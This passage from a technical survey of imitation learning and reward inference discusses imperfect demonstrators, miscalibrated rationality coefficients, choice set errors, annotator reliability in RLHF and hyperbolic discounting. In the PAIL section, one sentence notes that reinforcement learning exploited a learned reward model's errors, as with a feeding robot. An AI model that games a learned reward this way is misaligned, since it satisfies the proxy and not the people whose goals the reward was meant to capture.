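With the same number of demonstrations, plain cloning succeeded at Square more than twice as often when it learned from the experienced pair instead of the inexperienced one. Adding memory to the policy nearly closed the gap on Can but not on Square. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that memory helps because people do not act only on what they currently see. For example, an operator may pause above the nut and then move, even though the view has not changed. Only a policy with memory can tell those two moments apart.

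The experiments measured whether the policies succeeded, so they do not show which mistakes or hesitations the policies copied. The operators differed in speed, in how steadily they moved the arm and in mistakes such as missed grasps. Slowness alone could explain some of the failures. The inexperienced pair's Square demonstrations averaged 357 steps, with a standard deviation of 150, and policies had only 500 steps to finish, so a policy that matched the pair's pace would sometimes run out of time.

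### When weaker demonstrations help

On the Square task, adding the two inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the two experienced operators' lowered the success rate of plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. Adding the two adequate operators' demonstrations instead raised the latter only slightly more. Quality still mattered, since 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator gave better results than 300 from all six operators, although part of that advantage may come from learning a single person's style.

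Adding a weaker operator's demonstrations can make a policy more or less accurate. Suppose a policy learns where to close the gripper by averaging the positions the operators chose, and each operator aims at the right spot but misses by a random amount. If two operators are equally accurate and all demonstrations count equally, adding a third operator makes the average more accurate only if the variance of the third operator's misses is less than 2.5 times that of either of the other two. If each operator's demonstrations are instead weighted in inverse proportion to the variance of that operator's misses, even a very inaccurate third operator helps slightly.

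That reasoning assumes that everyone is trying to do the task properly. In another robomimic dataset, one operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. In one, the operator put the can in the right bin, and in the other, deliberately threw it away. The policy with memory succeeded 70% of the time after training on both kinds, although 100 good demonstrations are enough for near-perfect results. Two reinforcement-learning methods that work from recorded data did worse, at 44.7% and 6.0%, although their reward marked which demonstrations had succeeded.

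### Estimating skill while learning the task

ILEED, a method from Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, needs to know only who recorded each demonstration. It assumes that operator $i$ follows the best policy $\pi^*$ part of the time and otherwise acts at random. With $|A|$ possible actions, the operator's choices in situation $s$ have probabilities

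$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

The skill $\rho_i(s)$ is 1 for a perfect operator and 0 for one who acts at random. ILEED learns one list of numbers for the skills each situation requires and another for each operator's abilities, and computes $\rho$ from how well the two match, so an operator's skill can vary with the situation. Training adjusts the policy and the skill estimates together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Behavioural cloning is the special case where every $\rho$ is fixed at 1, so it implicitly assumes that every operator is perfect.

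Suppose there are four ways to grasp the nut and only one works. Operators A and B each have a skill of 0.9, and operator C has a skill of 0.2. By the formula, A and B each choose the right grasp 92.5% of the time, and C chooses it 40% of the time. All three record the same number of demonstrations. The task involves five independent choices like this one, and any wrong choice makes it fail.

| Training | Right choice | All five right |
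|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 75% | 24% |
| Weights proportional to skill | 87% | 51% |
| A and B only | 92.5% | 68% |
| ILEED, if it recovers $\pi^*$ | 100% | 100% |

Weighting by skill more than doubles the success rate, but the policy still copies some mistakes. ILEED can do better because it treats the wrong grasps as noise and removes them from the policy. Low-temperature sampling would also remove these random errors, even with equal weights. Skill estimates are more useful when data are scarce and a few bad demonstrations can change which action looks most common.

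For continuous robot movements, ILEED assumes that all operators aim for the same movements, but that less skilled operators' actual movements vary more around those targets. An operator with a skill of 0.25 has four times the variance of a perfect one. In the simplest version, with a single target movement, that operator's squared errors count a quarter as much in training as a perfect operator's.

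The demonstrations do not always determine the skill levels. The grasping data would be identical if A and B were perfect, C had a skill of 0.22, and the best policy used wrong grasps 7.5% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can rule out such alternatives under conditions that include knowing in advance which skills each situation requires.

On the Square task, ILEED beat cloning with memory by about 7 to 8 percentage points when both learned from a single pair of operators, and by 3 to 4 points with two pairs. With all six operators, where differences in skill should matter most, both scored 78.0%, so it is doubtful that the gains came mainly from telling good operators from bad ones. Chess provides better evidence that ILEED's estimates reflect real differences in skill. Using recorded endgames, it ranked five groups of human players in the same order as their ratings,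 although its estimates for the top two groups were almost identical.

ILEED can also combine the strengths of different demonstrators. In a simulated test with three tasks, each of three programs was an expert at one task and took the right action only about 10% of the time in the other two. The best of them scored 0.58 and ILEED scored 0.80. When all three programs were experts at all three tasks, ILEED scored 0.89 and the programs 0.94, so estimating skill slightly lowered the score.

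### Consistent and shared mistakes

ILEED models poor skill as randomness, so it can rate an operator as skilled just for being consistent. Suppose C always uses the same wrong grasp and records three times as many demonstrations as A or B. If the choice of grasp is the only evidence, ILEED's model fits the data best when C is rated as perfect and A and B as choosing at random, and the policy then learns C's grasp.

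A mistake that all the operators share is even harder to detect. If A, B and C were all trained to hold the nut in a way that slowly damages the gripper, they would agree and get high skill estimates. More demonstrations from the same people would increase confidence in those estimates. Finding the mistake requires information from outside their demonstrations, such as a measurement of gripper wear or a comparison with someone who holds the nut differently.

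### Weighting demonstrations by preference

People can supply some of that information by comparing demonstrations. Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, argue that comparisons are easier to give than precise confidence scores. Their method, PAIL, works as follows:

1. Ask which of two short clips from the demonstrations is better, and fit a reward model to the answers.
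2. Give each demonstration a weight that depends on its total learned reward.
3. Train a policy to imitate the weighted demonstrations.
4. Add some of the policy's own best recent runs to the demonstrations, ask for more comparisons and repeat.

For a demonstration $\tau$ with total learned reward $\hat R(\tau)$, the weight is

$$w(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\hat R(\tau)/\lambda)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp(\hat R(\tau')/\lambda)}.$$

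A large $\lambda$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small one puts almost all the weight on the few highest-scoring demonstrations. If A's and B's demonstrations score 10, C's scores 4 and $\lambda$ is 3, C's share of the total weight falls from a third to 6%. In a test on a simulated walking robot, very small values of $\lambda$ also hurt performance, probably because they left the policy too few examples to imitate.

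PAIL uses the reward model only to choose what to imitate, because a model fitted to so few comparisons is unreliable on unfamiliar behaviour. In one running task, the model's predictions correlated with the true reward at 0.86 on the demonstrations, but at only 0.12 on runs by an agent trained with a different method. Reinforcement learning that maximised the predicted reward could exploit these errors, as it did with the feeding robot.

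Cao and colleagues gave PAIL ten demonstrations and 60 comparisons for each simulated robot. In the larger of two groups of tasks, the demonstrations averaged 0.50 on a normalised scale, the best ones averaged 0.68, and PAIL reached 0.86. On the walking robot, weighting the demonstrations was enough to bring the policy close to the best of them, and adding the policy's own runs improved it further. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so these experiments do not test how well PAIL handles human mistakes in the comparisons. PAIL also gives each demonstration a single weight, so it cannot keep a skilful grasp and discard the clumsy placement that follows.

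If all the original demonstrations contain the same mistake, comparing them with each other cannot reveal it. PAIL might detect the mistake later if one of its own attempts avoids it and the person comparing clips recognises that attempt as better.

*Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (Huo, Wang and Xu, 2023) presents LERP, a method that changes how much each comparison counts without needing extra input from people. It builds on D-REX, which adds noise to a clone's runs and ranks them by the amount added. D-REX uses only the order of the runs, while LERP also uses how much their noise levels differ.

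In LERP, Huo and colleagues assume that a demonstrator misjudges the value of each action by a random amount and then picks the action that seems best. If these misjudgments follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, and larger misjudgments mean a lower rationality coefficient $b$. The demonstrator is then less likely to choose a very bad action than a slightly bad one, whereas in ILEED all random errors are equally likely when there is a fixed list of actions.

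### Demonstrations as good enough

Another approach is to state how far from perfect each demonstrator may be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward function $r$ that satisfies

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward under $r$, and $\epsilon_k$ is the most that demonstrator $k$ could be losing compared with the best policy. Setting every $\epsilon_k$ to zero assumes that all the demonstrators are perfect. Take the robot that should walk as far as possible, with demonstrations of 10 and 20 metres, and suppose it could reach 40. A reward of 0.3 per metre satisfies the condition only if the bounds are at least 9 and 6 points, so overrating the demonstrators would rule out the true goal.

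Loose bounds leave many reward functions possible, including useless ones that reward everything equally. Kim and colleagues choose the one that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor policy. They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. Under the learned reward, the truly best policy fell short of the optimum by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that models choices probabilistically, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Demonstrators who are all far from perfect can therefore reveal the goal together if each knows something different. The experiments did not include robots, and someone has to supply the bounds or tune them by trial and error.

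Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, avoid estimating skill altogether. They assume that people settle for acceptable results, and train a policy to beat each demonstration on a list of costs, such as distance from a target and fuel use. The loss for one demonstration is

$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \alpha_k(f_k - \tilde f_k) + 1\big),$$

where $f_k$ is the policy's cost, $\tilde f_k$ is the demonstrator's, and $\alpha_k$ sets the margin by which the policy must win. Suppose the only cost is how far the nut lands from its target, and $\alpha$ is 1. If A and B miss by 2 millimetres, C misses by 9 and the policy misses by 3, the losses are 2, 2 and 0. The policy has already beaten C comfortably, so C's demonstration no longer affects training, although nobody identified C as a poor operator.

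Shah and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lunar lander with demonstrations from non-expert players, who averaged 173 points. The main version scored 193, while behavioural cloning scored −75 and T-REX, which learns from rankings, scored −569. Four other versions scored between −487 and 6, so the method's success with human data depended heavily on which version was used. The method can correct a mistake that every player makes, but only if the mistake raises one of the listed costs.

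### Corrections that always count as good

A robot can learn from the results of its own attempts as well as from demonstrations. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a method of this kind, called RECAP, to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The robot attempts a task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.

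A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, with a large penalty for failure. RECAP uses these predictions to score each stretch of movement. If the robot needs 100 more steps on average, and after 10 steps it still needs 95, that stretch has an advantage of −10 − 95 + 100 = −5, because the robot wasted five steps. The policy trains on all the data, with a text label that marks each action's advantage as positive if it exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. In use, the robot always receives the positive label, to prompt the better of the actions it has seen.

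RECAP evaluates demonstrations in this way during the first, general stage of training, so it can label an operator's hesitation as negative. But when the team first fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of a particular task, they label every action positive, which they found worked slightly better. Later, they also label every human correction positive, whatever its calculated advantage. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable on the assumption that experts "always provide good corrective actions", but they acknowledge that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections.

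If human corrections are automatically labeled positive, a correction that wasted five steps would get a positive label, and the policy would learn to waste them too. Forcing the label may still be useful when the value network misjudges a correction, since corrections can start from situations that are rare in its training data. The main experiments do not compare forced labels with calculated ones, so they cannot show whether forcing the label helps.

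The full RECAP method more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Amin and colleagues did not compare the robot with its human operators, so these results do not show whether it outperformed them.

Some of the gains involved no corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts by the robot raised the number of T-shirts and shorts it folded per hour by 50%. Another test started with a shirt laid out so that the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. An attempt was labeled a success only if the collar faced up, so the labels could correct this mistake even if every demonstrator had made it.

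For box assembly, each round combined 600 unaided attempts with 360 that included corrections. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round and doubled after the second, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the corrections from that of the robot's own practice. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to a humanoid robot for shops and keeps its rule of labeling every human correction positive, regardless of the correction's estimated advantage.

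## Overestimating how rational the demonstrator is: grid-world experiments and a user study

A robot that infers an operator's goal from wasted movement can lose more steps than one that only copies the movement, because it may infer that the operator wanted the detour and plan more detours. The risk depends on the rationality coefficient $b$, the assumed reliability with which a person chooses better options. Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of setting $b$ too high, first with simulated people and then with seven real ones.

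### Learning rewards in a grid world

The setting is a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in the bottom right-hand corner. Each colour is worth a certain number of points per step, and the system has to learn those four numbers. It starts with 1,000 candidate reward functions and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after each piece of feedback. There are three types of feedback:

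- **Demonstration:** the person steers an agent across the grid. The system models each step as a Boltzmann-rational choice among the available moves, taking later rewards into account.
- **Comparison:** the person picks the better of two paths.
- **Emergency stop:** the person sees a planned path and chooses the point at which the agent should stop.

Earlier work usually set $b$ to 1 or some other fixed value for every type of feedback, but Ghosal and colleagues estimate it in a calibration phase. For each of four reward functions, they tell the person what each colour is worth and collect five pieces of feedback. Since they know these rewards, they can find the $b$ that makes the feedback most likely. They then use that value to interpret five pieces of feedback about a reward hidden from the system.

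For a simple choice, the fitted $b$ is the value at which the average reward predicted by the Boltzmann formula matches the average the person earned. Suppose paths A, B and C are worth 1, 0.8 and 0, and a person who knows this picks A six times, B three times and C once. Their average reward is 0.84, which the formula predicts when $b$ is about 1.85.

Calibration uses a known reward because $b$ and the reward appear in the formula only as a product. Doubling every reward and halving $b$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones.

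The main measure of success is regret, rescaled so that 0 means the agent does as well as possible and 1 means it does no better than acting at random:

$$\text{regret} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{learned}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

All three quantities are true rewards. In the example with three paths, a random choice earns 0.6 on average. An agent that took path B would therefore have a regret of 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

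### Simulated and real people

When the simulated people were much noisier than $b = 1$ implies, assuming $b = 1$ led to clearly higher regret than fitting $b$. The fitted value did about as well as the true one for all three types of feedback, and its average error was 0.05 to 0.06. Underestimating $b$ raised regret much less than overestimating it.

Fitting $b$ also helped with some simulated people whose mistakes were not random. For people who were both short-sighted and overly focused on the most intense rewards, average regret was 0.37 with $b$ at 1, 0.11 with the fitted value, and 0.05 with a perfect model of their biases. The standard errors were around 0.1. Fitting did not help with strongly optimistic people, whose behaviour no value of $b$ describes well.

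The user study was designed to make demonstrations difficult. The agent moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the participant did not press a key in time. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps of each path fell on each colour. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers fitted $b$ on four of the functions and tested it on the fifth.

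| Feedback | Regret with fitted $b$, compared with $b = 1$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | lower | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | no clear difference | 0.34 |
| System chooses which type to request | lower | 0.0001 |

Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, which left little for calibration to improve. Each participant contributed five of the 35 trials, so the p-values may overstate the evidence. Participants also always knew the reward they were meant to pursue, and their mistakes were mainly slips in steering and planning. An annotator who writes the wrong date for the Eiffel Tower, by contrast, may believe it is correct.

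### Why a high value does more damage

Suppose the person in the earlier example picks B from the three paths, which are worth 1, 0.8 and 0. Under a rival hypothesis, the paths are worth 0.5, 1 and 0. Both hypotheses start with a probability of 50%.

| Assumed $b$ | Chance of picking B if the true hypothesis holds | Chance of picking B if the rival holds | Probability of the true hypothesis afterwards |
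|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 0.00005 |

The person gave up only a fifth of a point, yet at $b = 50$ this one choice almost rules out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues explain the pattern with three propositions.

**A learner infers an optimal person's reward correctly at any $b$.** An optimal person picks the option $c$ with the highest true reward, so the true hypothesis makes the numerator of the Boltzmann formula, $\exp(b\,r(c))$, as large as possible. The published proof does not address the denominator. The argument is complete if the candidate hypotheses assign the same set of values to the options in different orders, because the denominator is then the same for all of them.

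Without some such condition, the proposition can fail. Suppose the true values of the paths are 1, 0.9 and 0, a rival hypothesis assigns them 1, 0 and 0, and the person correctly picks A. At $b = 1$, that choice has a probability of 44% under the true values and 58% under the rival, because B's true value is close to A's. The choice therefore favors the wrong hypothesis, but the error is harmless here because A is the best path under both.

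When $b$ is 0, every option is equally likely under every hypothesis, so a choice teaches the system nothing. As $b$ goes to infinity, the probability of any hypothesis under which another option is better falls to zero, leaving fewer hypotheses to share the probability. Confidence is therefore higher when $b$ is very large than when it is 0, provided the choice rules anything out, but it may not rise steadily in between. In the example with values of 1, 0.9 and 0, the probability of the true hypothesis falls from 50% to 39% at $b = 5$, then returns to 50% as $b$ goes to infinity.

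**After a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially in $b$.** Let $c^*$ be the best option and $c$ the one the person chose. The denominator includes a term for $c^*$, so it is at least $\exp(b\,r(c^*))$. Therefore

$$P(c \mid r, b) \le \frac{\exp(b\,r(c))}{\exp(b\,r(c^*))} = \exp\!\big(-b\,[r(c^*) - r(c)]\big).$$

For path B, the gap in reward is 0.2, so this upper limit is 0.82 at $b = 1$, 0.14 at $b = 10$ and 0.00005 at $b = 50$. The limit shrinks exponentially, but the likelihood itself rises slightly at first, from 0.33 to a peak of 0.38 near $b = 1.4$, then falls because it cannot exceed the limit.

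More feedback does not always correct the error. Take the ten choices from the calibration example (six of A, three of B and one of C), but suppose the system does not know the reward and considers two hypotheses. One has the true values, and the other assigns 1 to both A and B and 0 to C. With $b$ at 1.85, the ten choices favour the true hypothesis by about three to two. With $b$ at 50, they favour the false one by about ten billion to one, because someone who prefers A and almost never makes mistakes would almost never choose B.

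### The cost of underestimating people

Setting $b$ too low wastes good feedback. Suppose the person picks path A, and the system is again deciding between the true values and the rival that puts B first. At $b = 10$, this single choice raises the probability of the true values from 50% to 99%. At $b = 1$, the probability rises only to 60%, and the system would need to see A chosen 13 times in a row to become as confident. At $b = 0$, it would learn nothing from any number of choices.

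Underestimating $b$ hardly affected regret in the simulations, but it made the estimates of the four colour values less accurate. An agent can follow a good path with inaccurate values as long as they rank the available paths correctly. The errors could matter more if the agent later used the same values on a different map.

A wrong estimate of rationality ($b$) also does more harm when the system decides what feedback to request. In one simulation, people were very unreliable at demonstrations ($b = 0.1$) and very reliable at comparisons ($b = 10$). A system that assumed 1 for both undervalued comparisons, and correcting the $b$ it used to choose its questions made a large difference. In another simulation, the system assumed 10 for every type of feedback, when the true values were 1 for demonstrations and less for the others, and correcting the $b$ it used to interpret the answers mattered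 more. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring toward a low $b$ when calibration is impossible, which is sensible for interpreting feedback but can still lead a system to ask the wrong questions.

### When comparisons teach more than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that the system learned more from demonstrations than from comparisons only when people were fairly reliable. A demonstration seems to contain more information because the person chooses from every possible path instead of just two, but at low values of $b$ the system learned more from comparisons, even when people were equally rational in both tasks.

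A simplified version of the paper's explanation uses 16 grey tiles and four coloured tiles, each a different colour. The person likes one of the four colours, so the tile of that colour is worth 1 and every other tile is worth 0. In a demonstration, the person walks to any of the 20 tiles. In a comparison, the person chooses between two of the coloured ones. The table gives the average information gained in bits. Identifying the colour with certainty would take 2 bits.

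| $b$ | One demonstration | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 0.47 |

At $b = 1$, the person ends up on a grey tile 74% of the time, which reveals nothing about their favourite colour. A comparison leaves out the grey tiles, so even a careless answer is about the colours. At $b = 5$, the person nearly always walks straight to their favourite colour, while a comparison often shows two colours they do not care about.

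These results weaken the case for collecting demonstrations first and refining with comparisons afterwards, as Ibarz and colleagues did with Atari games. That order suits a skilled demonstrator. If the person finds the task hard to perform but easy to judge, a developer may learn more by starting with comparisons. The calculation doesn't account for how long each kind of feedback takes, though, so a developer with a fixed budget would need to know the information gained per minute.

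Developers can also train a reward model on both kinds of feedback at once instead of in sequence. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces a method for this, LEOPARD, which allows a separate $b$ for each kind. LEOPARD beat the usual sequence in all four of the paper's simulated tasks. But it also used rankings of the demonstrations that the usual sequence could not use, so the order of training may not explain the whole gain.

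The best mix of feedback for LEOPARD varied by task. Demonstrations alone worked best for landing a spacecraft and for a four-legged robot, while demonstrations plus comparisons worked best for a running robot. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so the experiments included only good demonstrators, whose demonstrations Ghosal and colleagues would also expect to be informative.

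### Options the person never had

A system can overestimate a person even with the right $b$ if it assumes they could have done something they could not. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the example of a disabled person using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills most of the coffee. If the robot compares that attempt with every movement the arm could make, it finds many that spill less and infers that the person wants to spill coffee.

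Suppose path A is too difficult for the person, so they take B, the better of the other two paths. With $b$ at 10, a system that treats A as available lowers the probability of the true hypothesis to 11%. A system that excludes A leaves it at almost exactly 50%, because both hypotheses value B above C. Lowering $b$ to 1 would reduce this error, but only by treating the person as careless when they made no mistake.

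Jonnavittula and Losey prove that if a person always picks the best option they have, a robot that assumes they have extra options can rule out the true reward and become certain of a wrong one. They also prove that leaving out options the person has makes the robot more cautious. In the worst case, the robot considers only the option the person chose. That option fits every reward function equally well, so the robot learns nothing.

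People have no reason to demonstrate bad options, so a robot cannot learn everything they are able to do just by watching them. If two options differ in reward by 1 and $b = 5$, the chance of seeing the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations is 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey generate alternatives that the person could probably have produced, by adding small errors to the demonstration or by using fewer or steadier joystick movements. Ten students tested this on a real robot arm that they could not control well enough to demonstrate the tasks properly. The method recovered the intended reward more accurately than assuming that every movement was possible or adding small errors alone.

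People can also fail to notice an option. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they overlooked a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices. The paper tests such errors by giving a simulated person and a robot different sets of possible paths across grids containing lava. It measures regret relative to a robot that knows the options the person actually chose from, so regret can be negative. Regret is also not rescaled, as it is in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues.

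| Was the best path available to the person? | The robot's assumed options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's options and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's options and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's options and others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the person's options and others | 2.06 |

A few trials with very high regret account for most of the last figure, which has a standard deviation of 6.4 over 24 trials. The median regret was zero in every row. Regret can be this high when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list, because the robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants.

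Freedman and colleagues conclude that robots should err towards assuming the person had a large set of options, while Jonnavittula and Losey advise assuming a small one. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of adding an option depends on whether it is better or worse than what the person did. Adding worse options that the person avoided, such as turning the cup upside down, makes the demonstration look to the robot like a sensible attempt, whereas adding better options that the person could not carry out or did not see makes it look like a deliberate choice of something bad. A developer who knows something about the person's abilities can combine the benefits of both recommendations by including the options the person avoided and leaving out those the person never had.

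### Estimating reliability in language-model training

Developers who train reward models for language models usually pool everyone's comparisons and, as *PEBS* (2026) points out, discard the record of who made each one. In effect, this gives every annotator the same $b$. The value of this shared $b$ matters less than in the grid worlds, where the candidate rewards all had the same overall size. A language model's reward model usually has no fixed scale, so doubling $b$ for everyone mostly halves the learned rewards. Differences in $b$ between annotators or comparisons do matter, because they determine which answers count for more.

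Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate $b$ for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the formula is

$$b = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $b$ falls around it. They tested this on questions with one correct answer and one biased answer, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Mistral 7B chose correctly 42.4% of the time before training and 67.6% after training with the variable $b$. With $b$ fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, it was right only about 1.7% of the time.

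The formula for comparisons shows why no fixed $b$ worked. If three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the correct answer, the correct answer gets the higher learned reward only if its label has more than three times the $b$ of each of the others, which a fixed $b$ rules out. The method therefore depends on the judge recognising biased answers. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed $b$. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The experiment does not show how well the method would work with real annotators, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

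Other methods estimate how reliable people are. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) alternate between estimating the right label for each comparison and estimating how often each annotator gives that label. Annotators can prefer either answer or call a tie, so guessing would score about 0.33. The 227 annotators of the MultiPref dataset had an average estimated score of 0.646. Using these estimates to choose labels and weight the training raised a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6% with direct preference optimisation, but a Qwen model's rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

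This approach doesn't require known answers, but it measures how much annotators agree rather than how accurate they are. Mistakes that annotators share therefore bias its results, just as shared mistakes bias estimates of robot operators' skill.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fit a single reward function together with a $b$ that depends on the annotator's background. Their data are 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants. People who were somewhat familiar with language models got a higher $b$ than the baseline group, and people unsure whether they had used one got a lower $b$. But Liu, Lu and Sun assume that everyone wants the same thing, so a group with unusual tastes would also get a low $b$, and training would give its preferences less weight.

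Using a single $b$ for each person also has limits. A doctor may judge medical answers reliably and code poorly, but the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the most common models keep an annotator's $b$ fixed in every context. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests repeating questions later, in different words or with the options in another order, to check whether annotators give the same answers. That would separate unusual but stable tastes from careless answers, though a person can also be consistently wrong.

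All these proposals concern people who compare answers. For annotators who write demonstrations, a developer could use something closer to the grid-world calibration, mixing in prompts with known facts and counting the annotators' mistakes.

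## Systematic human biases and what behaviour can reveal about reward

A low rationality coefficient $b$ allows for random slips, but many human mistakes follow a pattern. If someone gives in to the same temptation every week, more data can make a wrong inference about their preferences more certain. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models such a person, using the example of Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in.

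### Alice and the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues explain Alice's change of mind by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that arrives after a delay of $d$ counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. With $k = 1$ and $d$ in days, a person would take 100 dollars now over 110 dollars tomorrow, which counts as 55. But the same person would choose 110 dollars in 31 days, which counts as 3.44, over 100 dollars in 30 days, which counts as 3.23. Most IRL methods instead assume exponential discounting, with a weight of $\gamma^d$, under which a preference between two dated rewards never reverses as the dates approach.

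Suppose Alice gets 10 points when she eats a doughnut and −8 one step later, when she regrets it. She gets 5 points when she arrives at a café and 5 more one step later. The doughnut shop is four steps from her starting point, and the café is two steps past the shop.

| When Alice compares them | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.67 | 1.34 |
| At the shop door | 6.00 | 2.92 |
| Without discounting | 2 | 10 |

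Alice is what economists call naive, because she does not foresee her change of mind. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, meaning that she anticipates the change. If a route that avoids the shop takes two extra steps, reaching the café by that route is still worth 1.06 to her at the start. This is more than the 0.67 from the doughnut she would otherwise end up eating, so she takes the longer route.

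Suppose a system watches Alice on three evenings. On the first two, she passes the shop and goes in. On the third, the shop is four steps away in one direction and the café is six steps away in another, and she goes to the café. The system compares her true rewards with a rival hypothesis in which she prefers doughnuts. Under the rival, a doughnut gives 10 points with no regret, and the café gives 1 point on arrival and 1 later. Both hypotheses start at 50%, and the table shows the final probability the system gives to the true one.

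| The system's model of Alice | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes only | 2% | 0.03% |
| Random mistakes and hyperbolic discounting | 58% | 80% |

If the system assumes that Alice makes only random mistakes, it treats the café visit as the mistake, and assuming she is more reliable makes it more certain of the wrong answer. If it models hyperbolic discounting, her visits to the shop are weak evidence, because she would probably go in under either hypothesis. Her choice of the café from a distance is stronger evidence.

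Evans and colleagues got a similar result from a fuller model that infers rewards, discounting and random error together. After three episodes in which the agent chose doughnuts twice, the model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. That probability rose when they assumed less random error. A model that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts.

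They also showed routes like Alice's and Beth's to 120 people, who rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it as the best explanations. However, the participants had already seen evidence that the agent preferred the café. Even when people and the model agree, both could be wrong about a real person. Beth's longer route would also make sense for someone who wants to eat at a noodle shop and does not know it is closed.

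### The same behaviour from opposite wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's biases. Even a system that knows what the person would do in every possible situation can't identify the reward function from behaviour alone, because very different pairs of planner and reward function predict that behaviour perfectly.

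| Planner | Reward function | What Alice wants |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to nearby temptations | Café 10, doughnut 2 | The café |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else | To avoid everything she does |
| Acts like Alice whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
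| Reverses the sign of every reward, then gives in to nearby temptations | Café −10, doughnut −2 | To avoid the café most of all |

Watching Alice in more environments would not help, because all five pairs make the same predictions in every environment. Observing a person in enough different environments removes most of the ambiguity about their reward only when the person is known to act optimally. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function compatible with everything Alice does.

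Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and argue as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function generates Alice's behaviour, so no pair that fits her can be much simpler than a program for the behaviour itself.
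2. The pairs in the middle three rows need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.
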